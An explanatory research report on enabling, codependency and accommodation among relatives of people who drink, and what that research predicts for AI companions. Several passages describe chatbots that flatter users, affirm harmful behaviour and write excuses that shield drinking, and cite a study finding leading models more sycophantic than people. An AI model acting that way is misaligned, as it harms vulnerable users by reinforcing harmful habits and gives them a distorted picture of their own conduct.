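# Enabling, codependency and sycophantic AI companions: what research on accommodating support predicts

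## Support that keeps a problem going: the basic ideas

People who live with someone in trouble mostly try to help, but some of what they do makes the problem easier to continue. Psychologists and addiction clinicians have studied this kind of help for decades, chiefly in families coping with drinking, anxiety or depression. A typical case is a wife who phones her husband's employer to say he has flu when he is hung over. He can now also ask a chatbot to write his manager a short, believable note about a sudden fever. Either way, he goes back to work without having to explain the hangover.

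The wife's phone call is ordinary behaviour. In *Enabling behavior in a clinical sample of alcohol-dependent clients and their partners* (2004), Rotunda, West and O'Farrell surveyed 42 people dependent on alcohol, along with their partners, all in couples counselling. Most people in both groups reported that the partner had at some point taken over the drinker's chores, and had lied or made excuses for the drinker. Widows interviewed for *Alcohol and fatal life trajectories in Russia*, a study of men's early deaths, gave similar accounts. Two had made excuses to the husband's workplace, and one recalled telling her husband, "You'd better come and drink at home to avoid problems". The researchers count persuading a man to drink at home first as an attempt to control his drinking and later as enabling, which suggests how hard it is to tell the two apart.

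### Enabling, codependency and accommodation

Enabling means shielding a person from the consequences of a harmful behaviour, or making the behaviour easier, usually with the aim of helping. Baptista, Constant and colleagues (2024), in *The Translated and Adapted Brazilian Version of the Behavioral Enabling Scale*, describe it as a way for relatives to cope with their own stress, which can unintentionally keep drug use going. Their examples include giving money for the drug, taking the blame, nursing the user through a hangover and making threats they don't intend to carry out. By this definition, the wife's phone call is enabling if it makes it easier for the drinking to continue, whatever she intended and however the call looks. Questionnaires like those Rotunda and his colleagues used count acts that might reasonably be thought to have this effect, but other evidence is needed to show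 that they do.

Codependency is a disputed label for a person who organises their life around another's problem at the cost of their own needs. Neither of the two main manuals of mental disorders lists it as a diagnosis. Rotunda and Doman (2001) contrast it with enabling in *Partner enabling of substance use disorders*. Enabling describes an act, such as the wife's phone call on Monday, while codependency is a claim about what sort of person she is. She may have phoned because the rent was due on Friday, and a colleague who covers the husband's shift also enables him without organising their life around him. Rotunda and his colleagues found that some beliefs about the relationship went with higher enabling scores. One questionnaire item, reported by MDedge, is that a person should protect a partner from the harmful consequences of the partner's drinking, and plenty of people with no disorder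 would agree with it.

A third idea, accommodation, comes from work on anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder. It means changing one's own behaviour to spare another person distress. A father accommodates when he tells his daughter for the tenth time that the stove is off, and so does a mother who orders for her shy son in every restaurant. Repeatedly asking for certainty that a feared thing is not true, as the daughter does, is called reassurance seeking. Accommodation is a response to distress and need not involve drink, drugs or misconduct, but the terms can overlap. If the husband is panicking about losing his job, his wife's call accommodates the panic and enables the drinking.

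Enabling and accommodation both apply fairly well to chatbots. A chatbot that writes the excuse is enabling, and one that answers the tenth question about the stove is accommodating, as the father does. Digital accommodation is a convenient name for a chatbot taking the role of a relative who reassures or helps with avoidance. Codependency applies poorly because a chatbot has no sleep, friendships or career to neglect.

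### Reinforcement and the double loop

The usual explanation of why such help persists comes from the psychology of learning. In positive reinforcement, a behaviour becomes more likely because something welcome follows it, as when drinking with a spouse brings an evening of good company. In negative reinforcement, a behaviour becomes more likely because it ends something unpleasant, as when taking a painkiller stops a headache. "Negative" here refers to the removal, not to punishment. Baptista and colleagues write that relatives can make further drug use more likely through either kind of reinforcement.

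The Monday call shows how negative reinforcement can work on two people at once. At seven the husband wakes up ill and afraid for his job, and he asks his wife to make the call. She refuses, he pleads, and they quarrel until she phones. His fear fades within minutes, so he is more likely to ask again, and he has avoided one consequence of Sunday's drinking. Her morning improves too. The quarrel stops, the household income looks safe for now, and he may even thank her, so she is likely to phone sooner next time. In this double loop, each rewards the other for behavior that keeps the arrangement going, and neither has to want the drinking to continue. The relief is immediate, while the harm appears months later as a final warning or a bad liver test.

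Intermittent reinforcement is reward that follows a behaviour only some of the time. Laboratory animals that had received food for only some lever presses typically kept pressing longer than animals that had received it for every press, when food stopped coming. Suppose the wife refuses for three Mondays and gives in on the fourth. She probably thinks she is mostly refusing, but her husband has learned that pleading eventually works, so he has a reason to keep pleading through a long run of refusals. Empty threats can have the same effect. A chatbot that complies every time gives continuous reinforcement, but one that refuses and then complies when the user rewords the request gives intermittent reinforcement.

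These principles of learning are very well established, but a clinician has to find out whether they explain a particular marriage. The usual tool is a functional analysis, a record of what comes before and after a behaviour, used to identify what keeps it going. The same phone call might maintain the drinking in one household and make no difference in another.

Direct evidence that support increases drinking is limited. A systematic review, *Factors that facilitate treatment uptake for women with alcohol use disorders*, covers two relevant studies. Calkins and Brock studied 59 outpatients of a free clinic in Nebraska, all in relationships of six months or more, and concluded that some well-meant support might make drinking more likely. However, the study was small and descriptive, and partners may do more for people who drink more. Conner and colleagues studied 349 people who had never had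 treatment and found that their intention to seek it depended more on the consequences of drinking than on the amount they drank. This partly fits the concern about shielding people from consequences. But the consequences associated with wanting treatment included unhappiness, shame and guilt, which calling an employer to make excuses for the drinker would not obviously remove and might even increase.

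### The family as a system

From the 1950s onwards, several family therapists treated the family as a system in which each member's behaviour is partly a response to everyone else's and the whole tends to resist change. Say the husband stops drinking and wants to manage the household money again. His wife has run it for ten years and has good reasons to doubt him. She checks his sums, he resents it, they fight, and the old arrangement starts to look easier. In a related pattern, one member does too much while another does too little. The more she manages, the less he has to do, which leaves her with still more to manage. A chatbot, which doesn't get tired, could take the role of the member who does too much by drafting a person's awkward messages and settling their small decisions.

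The American psychiatrist Murray Bowen introduced the idea of differentiation of self, the ability to stay in close contact with other people and still think and decide for oneself, especially when they are upset. A wife who is well differentiated can hear her husband's panic and stay kind without picking up the phone. If she is poorly differentiated, she is likely to give in or stop speaking to him. Clinicians find these concepts useful for describing families, but they have been much harder to test than reinforcement. One popular offshoot, the theory that members of an alcoholic's family fall into fixed roles such as hero, scapegoat and lost child, has little support from psychological measurement. Only the outward part of Bowen's idea is useful for a chatbot, which is whether it keeps to a sound answer when the user is unhappy with it.

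### AI companions, sycophancy and training on approval

In this report, an AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for continuing emotional support or a personal relationship, whether or not the company sold it for that. Some products, such as Character.AI, offer characters to talk to. General assistants such as ChatGPT become companions when a person keeps coming back to them with personal troubles.

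Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm the user when that is not warranted. It differs from enabling, though the two often occur together. A chatbot can write the flu message without flattering the husband. If he adds that his manager is a tyrant and that everybody drinks like this on a Sunday, and the chatbot agrees without further evidence, that is sycophancy. The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people's relationships* (2026) describes a Stanford study published in *Science* in March 2026. The study found 11 leading models 49% more sycophantic than human respondents, and the models affirmed even users who described unethical or harmful behaviour. In three experiments with more than 2,400 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot left people surer that they had been right and less willing to make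 amends. However, a single conversation about a quarrel is very different from a year of asking a chatbot for help with Monday excuses.

Sycophancy comes partly from how companies train assistants. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developers use preference training to adjust it towards answers that people, or a model of people's judgements, rate higher. Raters reward useful qualities such as clarity and accuracy, but they may also prefer a soothing answer to an unwelcome true one. Where they do, training makes the model more likely to give soothing answers.

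The husband's half of the double loop can run much as before, because it needs only an excuse that arrives and works. The helper's half changes, because an assistant does not dread a quarrel and, in most systems, the model does not change during the conversation. The model was largely rewarded beforehand, in training, based on the judgements of people who have never met him. His wife learned to give way to him over several years, whereas the assistant starts with whatever tendency to give way its training left, and has the same tendency with millions of other people.

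### How many people use chatbots for support

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support or companionship in 2026 vary about tenfold, mostly because researchers surveyed different groups and asked different questions. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February. About half used chatbots, and one in ten used them for emotional support or advice. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, a Pew Research Center report on the same survey, found that 4% used them for companionship. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* reports that 20% of adults under 30 used them for emotional support, compared with 13% of those aged 30 to 49 and 2% of those 65 and over.

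The share is higher among people who already use AI. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adult users of generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, it was almost half. This suggests that the people with the most at stake are also the most likely to ask AI for help.

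A loose definition also raises the share. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Elon University, 2026) counts 27% of US adult internet users as "AI companion users", but using a chatbot for amusement is enough to qualify. In May, Rainie and Husser, who directed the survey, questioned 1,000 such users, whose answers are more informative than the headline figure. 31% considered their chatbot a friend, and 51% agreed that talking to AI made them feel better when stressed or upset, which is the kind of relief that negative reinforcement needs. Some had also noticed sycophancy, with 35% saying that the chatbot at times agreed with them too much.

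*Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026), however, reports a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England, of whom only 2.7% used chatbots for mental health support. Nearly all of those students also had help from friends, family or professional services, though about two-thirds still wanted more. The chatbot was one of several sources of help for them, so their position differs from that of a wife who is alone with the problem.

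Psychologists worry about chatbots, but their reports about their own patients are mixed. The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports a survey in which 97% of psychologists thought that chatbots may inadvertently reinforce negative behaviours or delusional beliefs. This was an opinion about what could happen; when asked about their own patients, 36% reported some dependency on a chatbot. Among psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 41% said that patients used them to reinforce healthy coping skills. Only 6.3% of the psychologists invited completed the survey, and those with strong views may well have been the most likely to reply.

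Many people, some of them very unwell, now take their troubles to AI assistants that companies have trained on human approval. Research on human helpers can predict how these assistants behave with a vulnerable person over months only if the loop of accommodation exists in families and continues even when the helper has nothing to fear from saying no.

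## Partners of people who drink: codependency as a theory and enabling as a measured behaviour

For much of the twentieth century, clinicians who tried to explain why a wife covers for a drinking husband looked to her character. Others looked to her circumstances, and a few researchers counted what she did without asking why. The explanation matters for any helper. If a wife calls her husband's employer with an excuse on Monday because she has a disorder, we would expect a helper without the disorder to refuse, but if she calls because she is under pressure, almost anyone in her place might do the same.

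### From disturbed wife to codependent partner

Treatment staff distrusted drinkers' families almost from the start. White's short history, *Fire in the Family* (2005), traces the view of wives as hostile intruders to an 1869 account by an inmate of a New York asylum. In the 1930s, one writer on alcoholism named domineering mothers as a main cause.

In 1953, Thelma Whalen sorted the wives of alcoholics she had observed at a family service agency into four types, which she named Suffering Susan, Controlling Catherine, Wavering Winnifred and Punitive Polly. The textbook chapter *Family Therapy* describes Susan as satisfying a need for self-punishment and Polly as having looked for a man she could dominate. Whalen hypothesised that marriage to an alcoholic resolved a deep conflict in the wife, and that her needs might therefore help to start his drinking or keep it going. On this view, a wife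 who phones her husband's employer does so because she needs a husband who can't manage without her. But Whalen met these women after they had married drinkers, so she couldn't know what they had been like before.

Therapists still embraced the idea. According to White, their typical opinion of the alcoholic's wife at mid-century was "I'd drink, too, if I was married to her." He credits studies in the 1960s with ending the consensus. In one of these, a 1964 study, Corder, Hendricks and Corder gave a group of wives a standard personality test, and the results did not support the earlier portraits. Most of the women in these studies belonged to Al-Anon, the support organisation for drinkers' relatives, so they may not have been typical either.

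The sociologist Joan Jackson had already offered a different explanation in 1954. She described a family's life with alcoholism as a crisis in seven stages. At first the family explains the drinking away. Then it tries to control the drinking and hide it from outsiders. When this fails, family life becomes disorganised. The wife takes over the household, may leave her husband, and rebuilds the family without him. In the last stage he recovers and the family has to make room for him again. A wife in the second stage, counting bottles and lying to the neighbours, looks much like Controlling Catherine. In Jackson's account, however, she is responding to that stage of the crisis, and her behaviour changes as the crisis does. AA Grapevine's *Stage Seven* (1955), a condensed version for members of Alcoholics Anonymous, mentions that Jackson studied members' wives. That probably helps to explain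 why her last stage is recovery, since the husbands in these families had at least reached a recovery group.

Jackson's approach has lasted better than Whalen's. *The family and alcohol* (Hurcom et al., 2000) reviewed five decades of ideas about drinkers' spouses and described a move from blaming them to treating their behaviour as a normal way of coping with stress. The psychologist Jim Orford and his colleagues developed the best-known current version, the stress-strain-coping-support model. In McCrady and Flanagan's summary (*The Role of the Family in Alcohol Use Disorder Recovery for Adults*, 2021), living with a drinker is a long-lasting stress that puts relatives' health at risk, and relatives cope with it in various ways, some of which work better than others.

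There is some evidence that wives do better when their husbands stop drinking. For two years, Moos and colleagues followed the families of men who had been in treatment. McCrady and Flanagan report that the wives of men in recovery were less depressed and anxious than the wives of men who had relapsed, and drank less. Some therapists of Whalen's school had instead expected a wife who needed a drunken husband to break down when he sobered up. The comparison doesn't show which came first, because a calmer wife may also have made it easier for a man to stay sober.

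The idea that a drinker's partner is disordered returned in the 1980s under a friendlier name, "codependency". Al-Anon, which wives of men recovering in Alcoholics Anonymous had founded in 1951, already used the word "enabling". In the late 1970s, treatment centres in Minnesota began to group alcohol with other drugs as "chemical dependency", and the term "codependent" seems to have replaced "co-alcoholic" for the drinker's relatives at about the same time. Ansara, in *The Relationship Between Codependency, Alcoholism, and the Family of Origin*, observes that "codependent" once referred only to people living with an alcoholic and came to cover anyone who grew up in a dysfunctional family, or behaved as if they had.

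In 1986 the psychiatrist Timmen Cermak proposed formal criteria that would have made codependency a personality disorder, but the profession did not adopt them. Melody Beattie's *Codependent No More* (1987) nevertheless became a bestseller, and by 1990 Co-Dependents Anonymous, a mutual-help organisation, had more than 1,600 registered groups. Treatment programmes added special tracks for codependency and lengthened some patients' stays to deal with it. According to White, insurers concluded from the growing list of symptoms, reasonably in his view, that they could not cover a disease that almost everyone seemed to have.

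### Objections to the label

The insurers had noticed the problem of definition. Beattie defined a codependent as someone who has let another person's behaviour affect them and is obsessed with controlling it. Haaken points out in *A Critical Analysis of the Co-dependence Construct* that Anne Wilson Schaef, another popular writer, counted everyone who lived or worked with an alcoholic as codependent by definition. No study could then test whether drinkers' wives are unusually codependent, because all of them would already count as codependent. Dear, Roberts and Lange compared published definitions in 2004 and found wide variation around four recurring elements: self-sacrifice, attention to other people's needs, suppressed emotion and attempts to control others. These elements give a usable description of a person under strain, but they would also fit many parents of a sick child.

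Haaken, a psychologist, objects more strongly to treating care as a disease. She quotes Beattie wondering whether a woman who endlessly looks after others is a good wife and mother or a codependent. Haaken answers that women with little power in their families learn to appease and smooth things over because they have to, and that the codependency books then present this as their sickness. She also objects to thinking of the family as a single organism whose members all gain or lose together, because this hides that one of them may control the money. But she thinks the books described real exhaustion, and that many wives felt relief at the idea that refusing a drinker's demands could be the more loving thing to do.

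Other feminist critics made similar points, which Elliott (2002) sorted into ten themes in a review at Stellenbosch University. They argued, for example, that the concept of codependency blames the victim, attacks traditional female roles and has too little research behind it.

The most important practical objection concerns danger at home. MDedge's *Treating Alcoholism Is a Family Affair* opens with Ms. Jasper talking to a nurse while her husband enters hospital for detoxification. People have told her that she is codependent and an enabler. She says that her husband becomes aggressive when she doesn't give him what he wants, and that he would hit her if she wrestled the bottle from him. McCrady and Flanagan report high rates of violence in couples where at least one partner has an alcohol problem, most typically by both partners. Giving in may be Ms. Jasper's safest choice that evening,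 even if it helps her husband keep drinking over the next year. A clinician who thinks of her as codependent could miss the threat, or could advise a refusal that gets her hurt.

### What recent reviews found

Research on codependency has continued despite these objections. Molina, Taiwo and Grey (2026), in *Co‐Dependency Revisited*, searched seven databases and reviewed 30 studies published since 2013. They found six ideas of what codependency is. Some researchers treated it as a product of gender roles and culture, as something that arises within relationships, or as an addiction or illness in its own right. Others traced it to early attachment and trauma, to psychological defences, or to personality and habits of thought. Many studies mixed several of these ideas.

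Across this variety, people who scored high on codependency tended to be more distressed, less sure of who they were and less happy in their relationships. Molina and colleagues rated their confidence as high for four of their nine main findings and as moderate or moderate to high for the other five. A high rating meant that most of the studies behind a finding were sound and did well on at least three of four criteria: quality, consistency, relevance and richness of data. It did not mean that codependency causes distress, since most of the quantitative studies were correlational. Only 11 of the 30 studies measured mental health outcomes, and a single reviewer judged the quality of them all. The findings are also somewhat circular, because several research teams included low self-worth in their definition of codependency, while others reported low self-esteem as one of its consequences.

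Some findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that codependency is a disorder. A Turkish team found that secure attachment, normally a sign of psychological health, predicted codependency among people outside clinical settings. Researchers in Pakistan linked codependency to poorer mental health in 41 parents of children with intellectual disabilities, whose long hours of care are hard to regard as a symptom. In Sweden, 32 parents of adults with drug problems said that other people had called them codependent before they recognised it in themselves. A Hungarian study of 407 adults gives more support to the idea of a disorder, because it found borderline and dependent personality traits in most codependent people, with about 16% showing neither. Molina and colleagues conclude that codependency is better understood as a way of coping within relationships than as a diagnosis.

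A second review, *Prevalence and Associated Factors of Codependency Among Wives of Alcohol Users* (Prabhu, Velayudhan and colleagues, 2026), covered 18 studies with 2,299 participants in India, Iran, Pakistan and Turkey. Estimates of how many wives were codependent ranged from 25% to 98%. Differences between questionnaires explain part of this range, but results also differed among studies that used the same one, the Spann–Fischer scale. One Indian team classed 63% of 100 wives as severely codependent, while another found low scores in 61% of 67 wives.

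Comparisons with other wives are more useful than these percentages. In one study included by Prabhu and colleagues, 30 wives of alcohol-dependent men averaged about 56 points and 30 wives of other men about 47. The difference is real, but individual scores varied so much that many women in the second group must have scored higher than many in the first. Prabhu and colleagues add that where wives are expected by custom to endure and sacrifice, a high score may only mean that a woman is meeting that expectation.

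### Counting what partners do

Enabling is easier to study than codependency because researchers can list the acts and ask how often they happened. Rotunda, West and O'Farrell built the Behavioral Enabling Scale in a counselling programme for alcoholics and their spouses. Its 20 items describe things a partner might have done in the past 12 months, each rated on a five-point scale from "never" to "very often". They include buying alcohol for the drinker, giving the drinker money for it, and taking over chores the drinker had neglected. A separate list covers 13 beliefs, such as the belief that one must do whatever it takes to keep the relationship together. Both members of a couple fill in the scale, so the partner's answers can be checked against the drinker's.

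The drinkers in the 2004 study *Enabling behavior in a clinical sample of alcohol-dependent clients and their partners* were 29 men and 13 women, mostly in their forties, who had lived with their partners for an average of 13 years. MDedge gives the figures for individual items, which count partners who answered "sometimes" or more often.

| What the partner did in the past year | Share of the 42 partners |
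|---|---|
| Lied or made excuses to family or friends | 69% |
| Did chores the drinker had neglected | 69% |
| Threatened to separate and did not follow through | 67% |
| Changed or cancelled family plans because of the drinking | 49% |
| Made excuses for the drinker's behaviour | 44% |
| Gave the drinker money for alcohol, or drank in the drinker's presence | 30% |

Only one of the 42 partners denied all 20 behaviours. If nearly every partner does some of these things, enabling can hardly distinguish a particular type of person. However, a partner had to report only a single act to be counted, and all the couples had stayed together long enough to enter counselling. The sample would therefore have missed partners who refused to cover for the drinker and moved out.

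The items also differ in how clearly they count as enabling. Almost anyone would agree that buying vodka for a drinker makes drinking easier. Washing the dishes a drinker left in the sink may remove a small consequence of drinking, but it also gives the children clean plates. The spouse of someone with a broken leg would do the same chores and cancel the same holidays, but the researchers had no comparison group of this kind. MDedge suggests that enabling may also reflect hopelessness, and advises clinicians to check partners for depression.

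Thomas, Yoshioka and Ager (1996), in *Spouse Enabling of Alcohol Abuse*, treated enabling as a set of habits that a spouse could change. Their Spouse Enabling Inventory is a checklist of things a husband or wife may do that make drinking easier. They used it with spouses of drinkers who refused treatment, first to identify each spouse's enabling behaviours and then to help reduce them. The paper reports clinical results for two cases, enough to show that the method can be carried out with a real couple. The larger trials of training relatives to respond differently came from another programme.

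Baptista and colleagues adapted the Behavioral Enabling Scale for relatives in general, not only spouses. They tested it on 400 relatives, most of them mothers, who had phoned a free Brazilian drugs helpline in 2015 and 2016. The researchers dropped two items that applied only to spouses and three more that fitted poorly with the rest, which left 15. They used half the sample to look for groups of related items and the other half to check the result. On a scale from 0 to 1, overall reliability was 0.71 in one half and 0.80 in the other, which met the researchers' minimum of 0.70. Some of the smaller groups of items fell below that minimum.

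The items formed six groups, including passive behaviour, minimising the drug use and dealing with its criminal consequences. Most of the groups were only weakly related to one another, so a mother who takes the blame for her son when the police arrive is not much more likely than another mother to tell herself that his drug use is minor. If a single disorder caused all enabling, the groups would probably have been more strongly related. Baptista and colleagues did not measure whether the sons' drug use changed.

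### Rewarding and punishing by turns

Two-thirds of the partners in the 2004 study had threatened to leave and then stayed. In the 1990s, the communication researcher Beth Le Poire had made this kind of wavering central to her theory of inconsistent nurturing as control.

The theory starts from a conflict of interests in the partner who is not addicted. Say a wife wants her husband to stop drinking. She also has a good deal of influence in the marriage because he depends on her to nurse him, handle the money and decide what his employer hears. If he recovered, she would lose some of that influence, and perhaps him as well. So when he is ill or frightened she looks after him, which rewards the drinking. When she is angry she shouts, withdraws affection or threatens to leave, which punishes it. She does neither consistently. Le Poire argued that this mixture strengthens the drinking she is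 trying to stop, because the rewards work as intermittent reinforcement and the occasional punishment does little to deter it.

Le Poire divided a couple's history into three periods: before the partner calls the substance use a problem, after that, and after the partner's first attempts to stop it have failed. In what they called an initial test, published in 2000, Le Poire, Hallett and Erlandson found that partners mostly rewarded the substance use in the first period, punished it more in the second, and did some of each in the third. Relapse was less common where partners had been consistent, both in punishing substance use and in rewarding other behaviour.

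In an earlier study, *Punishing Versus Reinforcing Strategies of Drug Discontinuance*, Le Poire, Erlandson and Hallett (1998) compared partners according to their own drug use and found that every group was inconsistent. Partners who used no drugs were the most indulgent but also tried hardest to prevent use, and the people they were trying to influence rated them the least persuasive. Former abusers were rated the most persuasive. The tactic most closely linked to a fall in relapse was rewarding alternatives to drug use, such as going out together sober, and partners who were abusing drugs themselves did this most.

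Researchers later applied the theory to men who identified as sex addicts. Men whose partners consistently punished the behaviour were the least compulsive, and those whose partners rewarded it were the most. Only the men supplied the data, and those who were doing well may have been more likely than the others to remember their partners as firm and fair rather than as part of the trouble.

These results support the theory's claim about inconsistency better than its claim about motive. Partners clearly do waver, and people whose partners waver seem to fare worse. But the researchers measured what partners did, and a wife can waver without wanting to keep her husband dependent. She may be tired, short of money, or hopeful because he has been sober for a fortnight. The theory's claim about what she stands to lose is close to the earlier idea of Punitive Polly.

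The advice to punish consistently has weaker support than the advice to reward sober behaviour, and following it could be dangerous in a violent home. McCrady and Flanagan's review of family research links recovery to partners who reduce negative and controlling behaviour and reward positive change, and links relapse to negative attitudes and strong emotional reactions in the family. Both lines of research favour rewarding sober behaviour.

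### What these studies cannot show about cause

Most of this research measured people only once, when they were already in trouble. A wife who makes excuses for her husband every week may be helping him to drink, but it is just as possible that his drinking gives her more to excuse. Poverty could cause both, since a family that would be evicted after one missed pay packet has more reason to drink and more reason to lie to the employer. Le Poire's studies covered longer periods but relied heavily on memory, and it is easier to be consistent with someone who is already getting better.

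*Evidence of Codependency in Women With an Alcoholic Parent* (Lyon and Greenberg, 1991) reports a well-known experiment with women students, some of whom had an alcoholic parent. Each met a male experimenter, presented as either caring or exploitative, who asked her to volunteer some of her time to help him. Women with an alcoholic parent offered more time to the exploitative man than to the caring one, and the other women did the opposite. The researchers took this as evidence that daughters of alcoholics are drawn to looking after people who exploit them, which is close to what the codependency books had claimed.

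The experiment measured an offer of actual time, whereas most codependency research relies on questionnaires. Lyon and Greenberg controlled how the man appeared, so his reputation probably caused the difference in offers within each group. They could not control who had an alcoholic parent, and families with a drinking parent differ from others in income, conflict and much else. The women were students dealing with a stranger in a laboratory, and nobody tested whether their help kept any problem going. Later research has given mixed results on whether alcoholics' children score higher on codependency scales.

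There is better evidence on whether partners affect each other's drinking at all. McCrady and Flanagan cite a meta-analysis of 17 studies with 10,553 couples, in which each partner's drinking predicted the other's. The effects were modest, at 0.19 from women to men and 0.12 from men to women, where 0 means no influence. These figures are for the partner's own drinking, and making excuses for the drinker might matter more or less. They do suggest that a partner is one influence among many, and that a wife who blames herself for her husband's drinking probably overestimates her influence.

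To find out whether enabling keeps people drinking, researchers would have to change the enabling and see whether the drinker's behaviour changed too.

### What to expect of any helper

Until such a test, pressure is the better explanation of why partners give way. Almost all the partners in the 2004 study had done so, and they all had a household to run with someone who drank. The practical way to predict whether a helper will give way is therefore to look at what the helper risks by refusing. A colleague who has covered one shift can easily refuse the next, while Ms. Jasper risks a beating if she refuses. Lyon and Greenberg's results hint that upbringing may also make refusal harder for some people, but a helper who had an excellent childhood and has a great deal to lose will probably still give way.

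For an AI assistant, the nearest thing to these pressures is what its developers rewarded in training. If they rewarded giving way, we can expect the assistant to give way even if it has no disorder or distress.

Limits that a helper enforces only some of the time probably help the pattern last. The evidence from couples is thinner on this point because so much of it depends on memory, but it agrees with what experiments on learning would predict. Assessing how firm a helper is, whether human or AI, therefore requires looking at responses to later requests as well as the first.

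## Teaching families to stop shielding a drinker: the trials of CRAFT

Trials of Community Reinforcement and Family Training (CRAFT) come close to the experiment that research on couples lacked. A therapist teaches a relative to respond differently to someone's drinking, and researchers record whether the drinker, whom the therapist has usually never met, enters treatment.

Only 6% of people with an alcohol use disorder seek treatment in any one year, according to *Enlisting Family Members to Address Treatment Refusal in Substance Abusers* (Psychiatric Times, 2006), written by CRAFT's main developer, Robert Meyers, and two colleagues. By the mid-1980s, researchers testing a behavioural treatment for drinkers had noticed that relatives could often bring in people who had refused treatment. They developed CRAFT to train relatives to do this.

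### What a relative learns

The therapist starts with a functional analysis of the drinking, based on what the relative has seen. A wife, for instance, describes where and with whom her husband usually drinks, how he feels beforehand, what he gets from drinking and what problems it causes him. What he gets from it suggests what might replace it, since a man who drinks for company will need other company. The problems may later give him a reason to stop.

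She then rewards him with attention, praise and small favours when he is sober, and withholds them when he has been drinking. Meyers and his colleagues give the example of a relative who routinely heats up dinner for someone who comes home late and drunk. The dinner is a kindness, but it may reward the drinking because it comes straight after.

She also lets him face some consequences. If she has been paying his bills to save him late fees, she tells him in advance that she will gladly help with them whenever he is sober. If he doesn't stay sober long enough, the bills go unpaid and he gets the fee. Psychiatric Times limits this advice to what is reasonable and safe. A late fee would teach him a lesson without doing much harm, but an eviction would punish the children too.

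The therapist and relative practise saying these things calmly, because after years of trouble the relative is often angry, and angry talk doesn't get drinkers into treatment. They also plan for violence. Hellum, Bilberg and colleagues (2022), in *Primary Outcome from a cluster-randomized trial of three formats*, list eight session topics, including recognising early signs of violence and drawing up a safety plan. This is needed, they explain, because some of the relative's new responses are meant to be unpleasant for the drinker. Someone like Ms. Jasper, who expected her husband to hit her if she took his bottle away, would need that plan before she changed anything else.

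The last step is to suggest treatment. The relative learns to do this when the drinker is sober and thinking about the consequences of his drinking. She also learns to have a treatment place ready, because he would probably lose his willingness during a long wait. Meanwhile, she sets goals for her own life that she can pursue whether or not he ever agrees to treatment.

### One Sunday evening

Suppose the wife who phones her husband's employer on Mondays takes this training. She works out that he starts drinking at about five on Sundays, when he begins to dread the week, and that the dread lifts by the second glass. She also notices that she plays a part by sitting with him while he drinks, keeping his dinner warm and ringing his manager in the morning.

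On Thursday, when he is sober, she tells him she would like them to go for a walk at five on Sunday and then cook together. She also tells him she won't ring his work again. The walk is meant to give him some of what he gets from drinking. If he comes, she tells him how much she enjoyed it.

This Sunday he goes to a friend's house instead and comes home drunk at nine. His dinner is cold in the fridge. She says she is going upstairs to read and hopes to see him at breakfast, and she doesn't argue about the drinking. If he starts shouting in the way that has led to violence before, she leaves for her sister's, where she already keeps a bag.

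At seven on Monday he asks her to make the call. She says she is sorry he feels so ill, but he will have to ring himself. He handles the call badly, and his manager asks to see him on Tuesday. That evening he is sober and worried about the meeting. She tells him that a clinic could see him on Wednesday and offers to drive him there. He may well say no. If he does, she keeps to the new routine and asks again at the next opportunity.

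### Al-Anon and the Johnson intervention

Al-Anon would instead have encouraged her to practise "loving detachment", which means accepting that she has no power over the drinking, no longer organising her life around it and finding support among other members. Al-Anon also discourages covering up for a drinker, so she still wouldn't ring the manager, but she wouldn't plan the Sunday walk as a way of changing him.

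The Johnson Institute's intervention is a planned confrontation. With a therapist's help, the wife gathers relatives, friends and perhaps colleagues, and they rehearse what each will say. They then meet her husband together, tell him what his drinking has done to them and press him to accept treatment, often with an ultimatum, such as that she will move out if he refuses.

*Engaging the unmotivated in treatment for alcohol problems* (Miller, Meyers and Tonigan, 1999) compared the three approaches by randomly assigning 130 relatives of drinkers who were refusing treatment to up to 12 hours of CRAFT, preparation for a Johnson intervention, or Al-Anon facilitation. In Al-Anon facilitation, a therapist introduces Al-Anon's ideas in individual sessions and encourages the relative to take part in Al-Anon. In the CRAFT group, 91% of the relatives were women and two-thirds were the drinker's spouse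 or partner. Over the next six months, 64% of the drinkers in the CRAFT group entered treatment, compared with 30% in the Johnson group and 13% in the Al-Anon group.

The Johnson group did poorly mainly because about 70% of its relatives decided not to go through with the confrontation. Of those who did, about three-quarters got the drinker into treatment. These families may have had more allies, or a drinker who was already half persuaded, so their results don't prove that confrontation would work for any family that tried it. However well it works for those who try it, confrontation can't help many drinkers if most relatives won't go through with it.

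Al-Anon's figure is low partly because the researchers measured how many drinkers entered treatment, and Al-Anon doesn't ask relatives to get anyone into treatment. It aims to help the relatives themselves, and The Carlat Report's *Introducing CRAFT* notes that their well-being improved by a similar amount in all three groups.

The same article adds that parents had more success than spouses. In a separate study of drug users, 83% of parents got their adult child into treatment, compared with 31% of other relatives. The researchers suggested, as one explanation, that parents worry less about violent retaliation. This would fit the idea that a helper's firmness depends on the risks of refusing, although a later Danish analysis found no clear difference between parents and partners.

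### Tougher comparisons

Archer, Harwood and colleagues (2020), in *Community reinforcement and family training and rates of treatment entry*, reviewed 14 studies with 691 relatives who had received some form of CRAFT. In the studies that randomly assigned relatives to CRAFT or something else, the family member they were concerned about was about twice as likely to enter treatment with CRAFT. However, rates of treatment entry varied widely, from 12.5% to 86%.

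Format seemed to explain some of the variation in how often drinkers and drug users entered treatment. The rates were 13% to 40% with self-help workbooks, 60% with group sessions and 12.5% to 71% with individual sessions. The two programmes that offered both individual and group sessions did best, with 77% and 86%. But the 86% came from a 1986 study of seven relatives, and in the other programme only about half of the relatives attended the group sessions, which led to no additional treatment entries. For gambling, CRAFT did no better than the comparison. This may not be because of gambling itself, since all the gambling studies came from one Canadian team, most relied on workbooks and none had treatment for the gambler attached. Archer and colleagues rated 12 of the 14 studies as weak in quality, and the 1999 trial was one of the two better ones.

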